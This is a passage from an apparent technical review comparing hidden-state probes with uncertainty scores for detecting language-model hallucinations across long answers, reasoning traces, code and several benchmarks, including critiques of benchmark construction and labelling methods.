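| Linear probe | 0.854 / 0.867 | 0.856 / 0.873 | 0.918 / 0.948 | 0.845 / 0.864 |
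| LoRA probe | 0.894 / 0.905 | 0.896 / 0.906 | 0.965 / 0.983 | 0.885 / 0.875 |

On LongFact, the linear probe beats the best uncertainty score by 0.09 for the smaller model and 0.15 for the larger one. On HealthBench, it leads by 0.19 and 0.23. The probe did as well on these unfamiliar medical questions as on LongFact, while the uncertainty scores did worse by 0.06 to 0.11. The probe transferred much better here than in most of the earlier tests, perhaps because the form of the answer and the labelling procedure stayed the same.

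On short answers, the result depends on the model. On TriviaQA, token entropy beats the linear probe by 0.02 AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B, but the probe leads by 0.11 for Llama-3.3-70B. Obeso and colleagues' version of TriviaQA is easier than the one in other studies, because they sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right all five times or not at all. This removed the cases where the model's knowledge was least certain, which probably helps explain the high AUROCs.

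The probes also did well on MATH, although their training data had no labelled mathematical solutions. Each MATH solution's score was the highest score of any of its tokens. A longer solution has more chances to contain a high-scoring token, so this score may partly reflect length. Semantic entropy did slightly better than the linear probe for the smaller model, but worse for the larger one.

The linear probe's lead is larger for the 70-billion-parameter model on all four datasets, which counts against the idea that probes would lose their advantage as models grow. But the comparison leaves out P(True), which improved with model size in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. The uncertainty scores also were not trained on the 25,000 labelled answers. The comparison included no classifier that combined these scores or used the text of the entities, so the results do not measure conditional gain.

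#### From AUROC to practical use

The LoRA probe for Llama-3.3-70B caught 72% of the hallucinated entities on LongFact at a threshold that flagged 10% of the supported ones. In an answer with 80 real entities and 20 invented ones, the probe would flag about 14 of the invented entities and eight of the real ones. The linear probe would catch about 13 of the invented entities, and semantic entropy about eight.

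Obeso and colleagues also used LoRA probes to stop an answer as soon as any token's score exceeded a threshold. They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and answered fewer than 30% of those correctly. Lowering the threshold raised the share of attempted questions that the model answered correctly. But the researchers estimate that a meaningful reduction in hallucinations would also eliminate about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical.

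A penalty on changes to the model's output can limit the side effects of LoRA. When this penalty had half the weight in training, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the MMLU test stayed about the same, and a judge model preferred the modified model's answers to the original's 53% of the time. The AUROC on LongFact was 0.890, compared with 0.894 in the main results, so most of the benefit of LoRA remained.

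#### Training on one form and testing on another

Short answers are much easier to label than long ones, but a probe trained only on short answers may be worse at predicting errors in long ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes trained on TriviaQA's short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on LongFact than probes trained on long answers, and adding more short answers did not close the gap. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long answers had an AUROC less than 0.05 below that of probes trained on short ones. Long answers may work better as training data because they contain more kinds of entity, or because the probe has to learn to ignore differences in style.

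LoRA probes also transferred between models. When one model's probe scored another model's answers, the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the first model's own answers, so much of the signal must be available to any model that reads the text. Liu and colleagues found a similar result with Gemma and LLaMA2. Probes on larger models did better, possibly because those models know more facts or because their adapters have more parameters.

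### Other probes for long answers

Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, make a more modest claim about accuracy, that their probe performed about as well as methods that draw many samples. The probe needs only the answer itself and used up to 100 times less computation. They tested models of up to 405 billion parameters. Like Obeso and colleagues' probes, theirs could also use the hidden states of a small open model to judge a different model's answers.

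In both studies, a probe can replace repeated sampling for long answers, but their results differ on whether it detects more errors. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, the linear probe beat semantic entropy by at least 0.13 on both long-answer datasets. Semantic entropy has no single standard version for long texts, so the size of a probe's lead over sampling may depend on how the researchers divide a long answer into parts and compare the samples.

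Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network. On annotated LongFact answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they report an AUROC of 0.953 for the network and 0.902 for a linear probe. They report 0.922 for the network and 0.834 for the linear probe on TriviaQA, but on HealthBench the linear probe scored 0.01 higher than the network.

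These results are hard to trust for two reasons. Every probe's AUROC is identical to its accuracy to four decimal places, although the two measures are different. Perplexity also has an AUROC of only 0.30 on TriviaQA, far below chance, whereas Obeso and colleagues found 0.90 for perplexity on Llama-3.1-8B's TriviaQA answers.

The way Liang and Wang count tokens may explain part of the difference. They evaluate detectors token by token, so ordinary words outside the entities may count as correct tokens. A probe could then get a high AUROC partly by separating entities from ordinary words, while perplexity could do badly because ordinary words are often hard to predict. The network may still be better than a linear probe, but its lead over uncertainty scores in this test is weak evidence that it detects errors better.

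### Reasoning traces

Reasoning models write a long trace of intermediate steps before they answer. Averaging over such a trace can hide a single mistake. If one wrong token in a trace of 10,000 has a probability of 0.2, it raises the average negative log-probability by only 0.00016, compared with 0.54 in a three-token answer. The tokens of the final answer may not help either, because the answer is usually settled in the trace before the model writes it. Sampling also takes much more computation, since each additional answer requires another trace.

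The text of a reasoning trace can contain signs of trouble that a short answer lacks. The model may backtrack, check the same result several times or write much more than usual. Anyone who can read the trace can count these signs without access to the model's hidden states.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with such a classifier. Two versions of Qwen3, with four and eight billion parameters, each wrote 144,000 traces on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. The smaller model reached a wrong answer in 20% of its traces, and the larger one in 17%.

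The probe is a small transformer with at least 15 million parameters. It divides the trace into steps of at least 400 tokens, takes the hidden states of two layers at one position in each step, and predicts whether the final answer is right. The text classifier uses boosted decision trees on 11 features. These include how often the model verifies, derives or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and the number and average length of the sentences.

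| Detector | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on text features | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Boosted trees on text features | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Boosted trees on text features and probe score | 0.815 | 0.813 |

The probe's lead over boosted trees is about 0.035 for both models. The intervals exclude zero, but the lead is smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance as the minimum for concluding that a probe used information in the hidden states. The probe's lead over logistic regression on the same features would have passed that threshold, so the choice of baseline matters.

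Adding the probe's score to the text features raises the AUROC by 0.037 and 0.041, while adding the text features to the probe raises it by less than 0.005. The hidden states therefore seem to contain nearly all the useful information in the 11 text features, and a little more.

Two problems make the size of this gain uncertain. The detection test doesn't include a score based on token probabilities, and such a score might account for some of the gain. Also, for about half of the traces, an indexing error took the hidden state for the final step from an earlier step. The probe might have had a higher AUROC with the correct positions.

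#### Which reasoning errors the probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues also restarted the models from several points in each wrong trace and recorded how often the models reached the right answer. More than half of the wrong traces were on problems that the model almost never solved, even from the beginning. In others, the model could still succeed until a particular step, or could have recovered at any point the researchers tested.

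With a threshold of 0.5, the probe for the larger model missed about 80% of the errors that the model could not recover from, whether recovery was impossible from the start or became impossible at a later step, but only 47% of those it could still have avoided on another attempt. Semantic entropy has a similar weakness.

This weakness can be avoided. Another probe on the same hidden states, trained partly on how often the restarts succeeded, gave lower scores to traces that became unrecoverable partway through than to those that stayed recoverable. But its overall AUROC for wrong answers was about 0.025 lower.

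Probes did not do well at finding the step where a trace became hopeless. For the smaller model, a probe trained to find that step came within two steps of it in 46% of cases. A rule that always picked the same relative position, late in the trace, did so in 47%.

Subhnil and colleagues did include token probabilities, but they tried to predict the type of failure, separating problems that the model could not solve from those where it went wrong partway. Their baselines used the question, the trace and five statistics of the token log-probabilities. The best baseline had an AUROC of 0.62 for the smaller model and 0.67 for the larger one, while a classifier on ordinary hidden states had 0.58 and 0.65. A classifier on the activations of transcoders, which are networks that represent a layer's computation with many sparse features, reached 0.67 and 0.72.

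According to Subhnil and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) probes for a closely related target, whether an intermediate answer within a trace is correct. The MATH test by Obeso and colleagues is the best evidence here for how probes compare with token probabilities on finished solutions. That test used ordinary chat models, so the result may not apply to much longer traces.

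### Code

Code combines fixed syntax with free choices, such as variable names. A program may therefore contain unlikely tokens that don't affect whether it works, but one wrong operator can make it fail. Correctness labels for code are unusually clear because researchers can run the program on a set of tests, although passing them doesn't guarantee that the program is correct for every input.

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion language models, which start with masked positions and fill them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. It also tests Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary code model. Its probe is similar to Cho and colleagues' two-average detector, but uses passing and failing programs instead of right and wrong answers.

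One study of code generation compared only attempts at the same problem, then averaged the AUROC over problems with both passing and failing attempts. A detector therefore gets no credit for recognising that a problem is hard. For Qwen2.5-Coder, on 448 attempts at 56 problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.703 for the average log-probability of the program's tokens.

For DiffuCoder, a diffusion model with about seven billion parameters, the probe scored 0.842 and token entropy scored 0.838. A third method, which measures how well the model predicts the tokens of the finished program when they are hidden, scored 0.798. These figures follow the paper's text, which also describes the probe as slightly ahead of the best confidence score. That description fits a lead of 0.004 better than one of 0.044. The comparison covers only 95 attempts at 19 problems, so small differences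 mean little.

Miglani and colleagues also chose the probe's best layer using the test answers, which favors the probe, so its lack of a consistent lead is more convincing than a small lead would have been.

The probe detects more than surface style. When the researchers made small changes to working programs, such as replacing < with <=, a DiffuCoder probe separated the edited programs that still passed from those that failed, with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69 on two sets of problems. These edited programs have no uncertainty scores, so the test doesn't show whether the probe adds anything to one.

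### Results by form of answer

The next table combines the results for each form of answer. For the two Llama models, each cell lists the smaller model first, and the results are for the linear probe. The AUROCs in each row come from the same answers. Only the two sets of long answers can be compared across rows, because they use the same models, type of label and way of scoring entities.

| Answer form | Best uncertainty score | Probe | Source | Comparable with other rows? |
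|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, LongFact | 0.760 (perplexity) / 0.714 (semantic entropy) | 0.854 / 0.867 | Obeso and colleagues | Yes, with HealthBench |
| Long answers, HealthBench | 0.665 / 0.647 (both token entropy) | 0.856 / 0.873 | Obeso and colleagues | Yes, with LongFact |
| Short answers, TriviaQA | 0.938 / 0.842 (both token entropy) | 0.918 / 0.948 | Obeso and colleagues | No: only questions always right or always wrong |
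| Written solutions, MATH | 0.852 / 0.793 (both semantic entropy) | 0.845 / 0.864 | Obeso and colleagues | No: one score for the whole solution |
| Multiple-choice letter, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.826 (trained combination of scores) | 0.829 | Li and colleagues | No: different model, and the scores had training |
| Reasoning trace, Qwen3-4B | None; text features reach 0.778 | 0.814 | Subhnil and colleagues | No: no uncertainty score |
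| Reasoning trace, Qwen3-8B | None; text features reach 0.773 | 0.809 | Subhnil and colleagues | No: no uncertainty score |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.703 (mean log-probability) | 0.677 | Miglani and colleagues | No: compares attempts at the same problem |
| Code, DiffuCoder | 0.838 (token entropy) | 0.842 | Miglani and colleagues | No: same reason, and only 19 problems |

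## How much of a detector's score comes from the benchmark?

Some of the highest AUROCs for probes, up to 0.998 on one popular dataset, come from tests in which the dataset supplied the answers. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu had a model write its own answers to questions from that dataset, their probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Supplied answers can also make uncertainty scores look useless, because a score that depends only on the question must then have an AUROC of 0.5. Pooling different tasks raised one probe's AUROC by more than 0.1, and changing how answers were marked lowered perplexity's AUROC by 0.27.

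### When the dataset supplies the answers

Many datasets pair each question with one right and one wrong answer written in advance, and the detector has to predict whether a given answer is wrong. The hidden states a probe reads depend on that answer, but semantic entropy is normally the same for both answers.

Suppose two questions each have one right and one wrong answer, and the semantic entropy is 0.9 for the first question and 0.2 for the second. AUROC compares each wrong answer with each right answer, which makes four pairs. The wrong answer to the first question scores higher than the right answer to the second, but the wrong answer to the second scores lower than the right answer to the first. The other two pairs each come from a single question, so they are ties and count as half, and the AUROC is 2/4, or 0.5. The same cancellation occurs for any two questions, so the AUROC is 0.5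 however well semantic entropy predicts the model's own mistakes.

#### A probe at 0.998 and samples at chance

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) used this design to compare probes with sampling scores. It tested three open models of seven to eight billion parameters on 400 items from each of four datasets. One was the question-answering part of HaluEval, where each question comes with a Wikipedia passage. ChatGPT was instructed to write the hallucinated answers, and a filter then selected the difficult ones (*HaluEval*, 2023).

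The table gives the range of AUROCs across the three models. EigenScore measures how spread out the hidden states of ten sampled answers are, and agreement is the average similarity among five sampled answers. Attention entropy measures how widely the last token of the supplied answer spreads its attention over the text.

| Dataset | Linear probe | EigenScore | Agreement | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
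| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.433–0.525 | 0.478–0.541 | 0.489–0.603 |
| HaluEval | 0.997–0.998 | 0.439–0.529 | 0.465–0.522 | 0.866–0.941 |
| FEVER | 0.921–0.960 | 0.497–0.527 | 0.425–0.468 | 0.580–0.686 |
| Simple facts | 0.998–1.000 | 0.489–0.528 | 0.502 | 0.639–0.774 |

The two sampling scores are near 0.5 because neither uses the supplied answer. Aiersilan gives the same explanation and expects sampling to do better when models write their own answers. These results are not evidence that a probe detects a model's mistakes better than sampling does.

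Some uncertainty scores would have allowed a fairer comparison. Perplexity and P(True) both depend on the supplied answer, and P(True) nearly matched a trained detector on three ordinary datasets in Cho and colleagues' tests. Self-consistency also depends on the supplied answer if it counts how many samples match that answer. Aiersilan instead measured how well the samples agreed with one another, which gives the same score for both supplied answers.

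The probe's result on HaluEval may also depend on how the answers were written. The right answers are reference answers from HotpotQA, which are usually a few words long. The hallucinated answers can be longer. For a question about which city two skyscrapers are in, for example, the hallucinated answer is a full sentence that names both buildings and places them in Albany. *The Illusion of Progress* found that hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer, so a probe could detect many of them from length alone.

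The attention results may also partly reflect the benchmark. On HaluEval, attention entropy worked best as a detector when measured in the model's first layer, which has done little processing. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. A difference in length or style between correct and hallucinated answers could have a similar effect, and would explain why such an early layer is enough.

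#### A simple probe at 0.952

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) also used supplied answers in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, but they checked for differences in length. They tested three models of similar size on TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogue responses, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. Their logistic regression probe had an average AUROC of 0.952. A score based only on answer length had an AUROC of 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on HaluEval-Dialogue and 0.511 on FaithDial, so length explains little of the probe's result. The check does not cover other features of the text, such as vocabulary.

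They also studied what the probe uses. Scoring each answer by its position along the line between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers gave an AUROC of 0.834. When they removed this direction from the hidden states, the AUROC of logistic regression fell to 0.499. That fall to chance is less informative than it looks, because it follows from the mathematics. Removing the direction gives the two classes the same average, and the weights that minimize the training loss of a logistic regression are then all zero.

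Logistic regression matched or beat 12 more complex alternatives in these tests. CLAP, which combines hidden states from all layers, had an AUROC of 0.928. The comparison suggests that a complex probe is unnecessary when the answers are supplied, and Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to that setting.

TruthfulQA has about five answers per question in their data, so a probe could benefit from seeing other answers to a test question during training. Cho and colleagues kept all answers to a question in the same split and still found similar AUROCs for comparable models, so the effect is probably small.

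Tests with supplied answers are suitable for a detector that will check text from other sources. They are a poor substitute for tests on a model's own mistakes, where Cho and colleagues' detector had a much lower AUROC.

### Twenty-two detectors and a text baseline

Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran 22 detectors on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of them on 11 other models. They argue that benchmark construction explains much of the reported progress in this field. Their main evidence is a baseline that had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval without using the model. It compares the words of the hallucinated answer with those of the reference answer.

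The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT is the paper's own probe, a logistic regression on the differences between the hidden states of four layers. The log-probability classifier is a logistic regression on statistics of the answer's token log-probabilities, such as their mean, minimum and variance.

| Detector | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
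|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Log-probability classifier | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Training can improve an uncertainty score considerably. On HaluBench, the mean log-probability has an AUROC of only 0.56, which is 0.35 below the two probes. The log-probability classifier, trained on several statistics of the same log-probabilities, reaches 0.76. It cuts the probes' lead by more than half, to 0.15, without using hidden states.

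The text baseline is harder to interpret. Its printed formula computes the similarity between the hallucinated answer and the reference, which gives one value per pair, so like semantic entropy it cannot separate the two answers. The researchers must have computed the 0.98 in some other way, and any version that uses the reference has information that a real detector would lack. A classifier trained on the text of single answers, like the one Li, Ma and Wang used, would be a clearer test of whether the wording predicts the label.

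The direct test on HaluEval is better evidence. DRIFT's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when it was tested on the model's own answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute most of the drop to how the benchmark was built. Part of the drop could also be because a model's own mistakes are harder to detect than supplied ones.

Other figures in the paper are a reason for caution. DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval is 0.96 in the main results, 0.91 in a table of checks and 0.64 in a table of transfer results. SAPLMA scores only 0.54 on HaluEval, whereas Aiersilan's very similar probe scored at least 0.997 on smaller models. The prompts may explain this difference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe putting the right and wrong answers in the same prompt, while Aiersilan gave the model one answer at a time.

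#### Were the HaluBench answers freely generated?

Hussain and Kantarcioglu give the most weight to HaluBench and RAGTruth, which they describe as datasets of freely generated answers. On HaluBench, SAPLMA and DRIFT each had a mean AUROC of 0.879 across the 12 models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that these probes detect hallucinations in free generation and that most other methods do not.

The description of HaluBench is mostly wrong. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, built the dataset from six sources:

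| Source | Items | Origin of the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 10,000 | ChatGPT wrote them on instruction |
| DROP, FinanceBench, COVID-QA and PubMedQA | 1,000 each | GPT-4o altered a right answer |
| RAGTruth | 900 | Models made the errors in ordinary responses |

Only 6% of the items are ordinary model output. Two thirds come from HaluEval, where the text baseline had its highest AUROC. A random sample of 500 items, the number Hussain and Kantarcioglu used, would include about 335 from HaluEval and 30 from RAGTruth.

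The altered answers are a harder test than those in HaluEval. Ravi and colleagues had GPT-4o make the smallest change that would contradict the supplied passage, so the right and wrong answers should be similar in length and style. Human annotators checked 50 items from each of these four sources and agreed with the labels 90% to 96% of the time.

The AUROC of 0.91 on HaluBench is therefore mainly another result on supplied answers. It also varied little with the model: SAPLMA had 0.891 with Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and 0.911 with Llama-3.3-70B. Every model read the same answers, so a probe that responds to features of the text would behave this way. The text baseline's AUROC of 0.77 on HaluBench contradicts the paper's statement that this baseline is at chance there. The probes still score 0.14 higher than this baseline, so they may detect more than wording.

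### The conflict over RAGTruth

RAGTruth contains ordinary responses from six models, which answered questions from passages, summarized news and wrote texts from structured data. Human annotators marked the words that the source did not support. Published AUROCs for probes on this benchmark still range from below chance to almost 0.9.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that all 22 methods had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57, and they call the dataset unsolved for detectors based on hidden states. Dubanowska and colleagues found higher values but traced much of them to differences between the three tasks. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, report 0.879 to 0.894. The three studies used very different amounts of data:

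| | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Dubanowska and colleagues | Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training responses | 400 | About 2,500 | 15,090 |
| Test responses | 100 | 450 | 2,700 |
| Models that wrote the responses | Not stated | Llama-2-7B | Six, pooled |
| Models that supplied the hidden states | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-2-7B | Three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B |
| Linear probe, tasks pooled | 0.46–0.47 | 0.80 | 0.88–0.89 |
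| Linear probe, within each task | – | 0.64–0.69 | 0.77–0.88 |

The 2,500 is an even share of the full training set for one of the six models.

#### A small sample near chance

The test set has only 100 responses, about 31 of them hallucinated, so random scores would have an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of samples. The AUROCs of 0.43 to 0.57 are therefore consistent with chance or with weak detectors, but not with a true AUROC near 0.88.

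The claimed range also doesn't match the paper's table. On RAGTruth, one detector has an AUROC of 0.78 and another has 0.39. The first, which measures how much hidden states vary over ten samples, scores far too high for a chance result on 100 responses.

The small training set and the choice of texts could both help explain the low values. DRIFT has 49,164 input numbers for Llama-3.3-70B, so it can easily fit chance patterns in 400 training responses. The size of the training set cannot be the whole explanation, though, since 400 responses were enough for an AUROC of 0.91 on HaluBench. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also describe their sample as news and question answering, which may mean that they left out the texts written from structured data. This would remove an easy way to score well on RAGTruth.

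#### Recognising the task

Dubanowska and colleagues built a classifier that flags every text written from structured data and nothing else. In the test set for Llama-2-7B, 82% of these texts contained a hallucination, compared with 35% of the answers and 34% of the summaries. With 150 responses per task, the rule catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 others. The AUROC of a rule with only two possible scores is

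$$0.5 + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{123}{226} - \frac{27}{224}\right) = 0.712$$

A rule that ignores the response did about as well as detectors that use hidden states. Published AUROCs on the same data were 0.704 for SAPLMA, 0.714 for a semantic entropy probe and up to 0.746 for ReDeEP.

A probe can easily learn this rule because the structured data is in JSON, a format with many brackets and quotation marks. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognise the JSON task from one hidden state, and it had an AUROC of 1.0. This shortcut could explain why their hallucination probe did much better on all tasks pooled together than within each task. ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.40 on the structured-data texts, so it ranked most pairs the wrong way round. The problem comes from pooling the tasks, and the original RAGTruth paper reported results for each task separately.

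#### Grounding probes

Rathmayr and colleagues use a separate model, which they call the observer, to read the source, the question and the finished response. They average the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the response tokens, reduce the result to 512 dimensions, and apply logistic regression. The reduction limits overfitting. The gap between training and test AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 without it and about 0.01 with it.

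Differences between tasks do not explain most of this result. Across the four observers, the AUROC ranged from 0.861 to 0.880 on texts from structured data, from 0.858 to 0.870 on answers, and from 0.770 to 0.838 on summaries.

These figures still pool responses from six models that differ greatly in reliability. Two of the models hallucinated in about 10% of their responses. Given the overall rate of 35%, the other four must have averaged about 47%. A rule that flags every response from those four would have an AUROC of about 0.68. A probe could therefore raise its AUROC by learning to recognise the style of the more reliable models. When Rathmayr and colleagues left a model's responses out of the training set, the AUROC fell by only about 0.02, which suggests that the probe does not depend heavily on having seen each model's style.

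They also compared the probe with detectors that do not use hidden states. When they asked the four observers directly whether a response contained unsupported content, the probability of "Yes" had AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728. The probe's AUROC on the same observer was always at least 0.166 higher. Response length had an AUROC of 0.712 on answers to questions but was close to chance on the other two tasks.

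The strongest baseline was LettuceDetect, a text classifier trained on RAGTruth's labels. Its larger version had an AUROC of 0.864, only 0.015 to 0.030 below the probes. A weighted average of its score and the best probe's score had an AUROC of 0.924. Rathmayr and colleagues chose the weights on the test set, but equal weights gave almost the same result. The gain of 0.060 over LettuceDetect alone is good evidence that an observer's hidden states add information about whether a source supports a response.

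The observer wrote none of the responses, so the result does not show that a model's hidden states reveal its own mistakes. Dubanowska and colleagues tested hidden states from the model that wrote the responses, and their probe did much worse within tasks. Their training set was also about six times smaller, so it is unclear whether the choice of model or the amount of data caused the drop. The main comparison in *Grounding Probes* also lacks token probabilities from the models that wrote the responses, so it doesn't measure how much better the probe does than perplexity.

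### Labels based on word overlap

Even when a model writes its own answers, the results depend on how the researchers mark them. *The Illusion of Progress* compares two marking methods. The first, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. It divides the number of shared words by the length of the answer to get precision and by the length of the reference to get recall, then combines the two into an F1 score. An answer counts as wrong if its score is below 0.3. The second method uses GPT-4o-mini to compare the answer with the reference.

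ROUGE-L penalizes correct answers for being long. If the reference is "Hartford" and an answer of $n$ words contains it once, the F1 score is $2/(n+1)$. "Hartford" alone scores 1, but "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" scores only 0.29 and counts as wrong. Wrong answers can also count as right. If the reference were "New London", the answer "New Haven" would score 0.5 and pass.

The next table gives the AUROC of three uncertainty scores, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with the judge's labels. NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into Google.

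| Score | Mistral, NQ-Open | Mistral, TriviaQA | Llama, NQ-Open | Llama, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 / 0.584 | 0.843 / 0.627 | 0.709 / 0.700 | 0.733 / 0.789 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 / 0.645 | 0.586 / 0.596 | 0.521 / 0.605 | 0.563 / 0.636 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 / 0.729 | 0.726 / 0.707 | 0.778 / 0.742 | 0.769 / 0.832 |

For Mistral on NQ-Open, perplexity's result falls by 0.268, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, but that percentage is relative to the lower figure. Relative to the original, the drop is 31%. The labels also change which score looks best. In this test, perplexity slightly beats semantic entropy with ROUGE-L labels but trails it by 0.145 with the judge's labels.

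The effect depends on the model. For Llama, perplexity's score as a detector barely changes on NQ-Open and improves on TriviaQA, so word overlap does not always inflate a detector's score.

The researchers checked the labels by having three people mark 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. About 74% of the answers that GPT-4o-mini marked as wrong were wrong according to the annotators, compared with 40% for ROUGE-L. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these figures exaggerate how often either method is wrong in general. They still suggest that GPT-4o-mini's labels are better, though far from perfect. Its labels also count refusals as hallucinations, whereas Orgad and colleagues excluded refusals.

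### Answer length as a baseline

Length can predict errors even with better labels. In *The Illusion of Progress*, wrong answers tended to be longer and to vary more in length. The paper suggests that models add detail to keep a false answer coherent, or that one mistake leads to others. The table gives the average AUROC over three datasets, with the judge's labels and five example answers in the prompt:

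| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of the samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between samples | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

For both models, the best measure of length comes within about 0.02 of semantic entropy. The best measure differs between the models, so someone who had to choose one in advance might do worse. The length of a single answer requires neither samples nor token probabilities, and for Mistral it beats perplexity by 0.06.

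Several detectors' scores also correlate with answer length. The correlation is 0.44 for semantic entropy with Llama and 0.63 with Mistral, and above 0.8 for the EigenScore with both models. This does not show that the detectors measure only length, because uncertainty about the facts could make answers both longer and more varied. Testing the detectors on answers of similar length would separate these explanations.

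#### What this means for probes

*The Illusion of Progress* tested no supervised probes, so its results apply to them only by inference. A probe could be more vulnerable to bad labels than perplexity, because it learns from them. If ROUGE-L marks long answers as wrong, a probe can learn to detect long answers, and its test AUROC will be high because the test labels contain the same mistake. Retraining the probe on better labels would remove this advantage. The paper's experiments on uncertainty scores don't show whether the probe's lead over those scores would then grow or shrink.

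This risk differs between studies of probes. Orgad and colleagues checked whether a response contained the reference answer, which does not penalize extra words. Kossen and colleagues' labels for short answers depended on word overlap, so their comparison of training targets is more exposed to the risk. Li and colleagues' benchmark, *OpenHalDet*, uses the same generation and labelling procedure for sampling scores, likelihood scores and detectors based on hidden states. Differences in labels therefore can't explain why one detector beats another on the benchmark, as they can when the results come from separate studies. But a trained probe can still learn the mistakes of the judge that labels the answers.

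## Does a probe judge the answer or only the question?

A probe can reach a high AUROC by recognising hard questions rather than wrong answers. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. Probes have beaten chance in some of these comparisons, so they don't rely on difficulty alone. But in the most detailed test, on logic questions, classifiers that read only the text did about as well as the probes. Errors that a model repeats in most of its samples are hard for both probes and uncertainty scores to detect.

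### How far difficulty alone can go

Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and the model answers 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones correctly. A detector that sees only the difficulty gives every answer to a hard question the same high score and every answer to an easy question the same low one. Nine in ten wrong answers then belong to hard questions, and nine in ten right answers belong to easy ones. In a random pair of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong one has the higher score with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The two scores tie with a probability of 0.18, and ties count as half, so

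$$\text{AUROC} = 0.81 + \frac{0.18}{2} = 0.90$$

The same detector cannot rank two answers to one question because it always gives them the same score, so its AUROC within a question is 0.5.

For some purposes this distinction doesn't matter. A system that looks up documents before answering hard questions only needs to identify hard questions. But a system that picks the best of several sampled answers needs a detector that responds to the answer, and so does anyone who claims that hidden states contain information about whether a particular answer is true.

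A probe at the last token of the question shows roughly how much the question contributes. On TriviaQA, these probes had an average AUROC of 0.75 across Orgad and colleagues' four models, compared with about 0.84 for probes at the exact answer, so about three quarters of the advantage over chance was available before the model wrote anything. Across all 40 combinations of model and dataset, moving the probe from the question to the answer raised the AUROC by a median of about 0.10.

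These probes may still detect more than the question's difficulty. With greedy decoding, the question determines the answer, so the hidden state at the end of the question could already contain information about that answer. Sampling removes this possibility because every sample starts from the same hidden state but can end in a different answer.

### Mistakes in an early test

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tries to separate the two explanations by giving logic questions of known difficulty to Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters. The model is looped, meaning it runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Each question lists some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. For example, given the fact that it is not raining and the rule that if the valve is not closed, then it is raining, the statement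 "the valve is closed" is true. Kirin measures difficulty by proof depth, the number of rules the model has to apply.

Earlier versions of the paper claimed that the probe predicted correctness before the model gave its answer. The probe's input was all the text up to a line that began "FINAL ANSWER". Kirin checked 1,557 of these texts and found that 56% already contained the correct conclusion. The probe could therefore have been responding to an answer already in the text instead of predicting whether a later one would be correct.

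The test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, leaked the label more directly. To hide the answer from the probe, Kirin cut each text just before the reference number first appeared, if it appeared before the final-answer line. Where the text ended therefore depended on whether the model had written the right number, which also determined the label.

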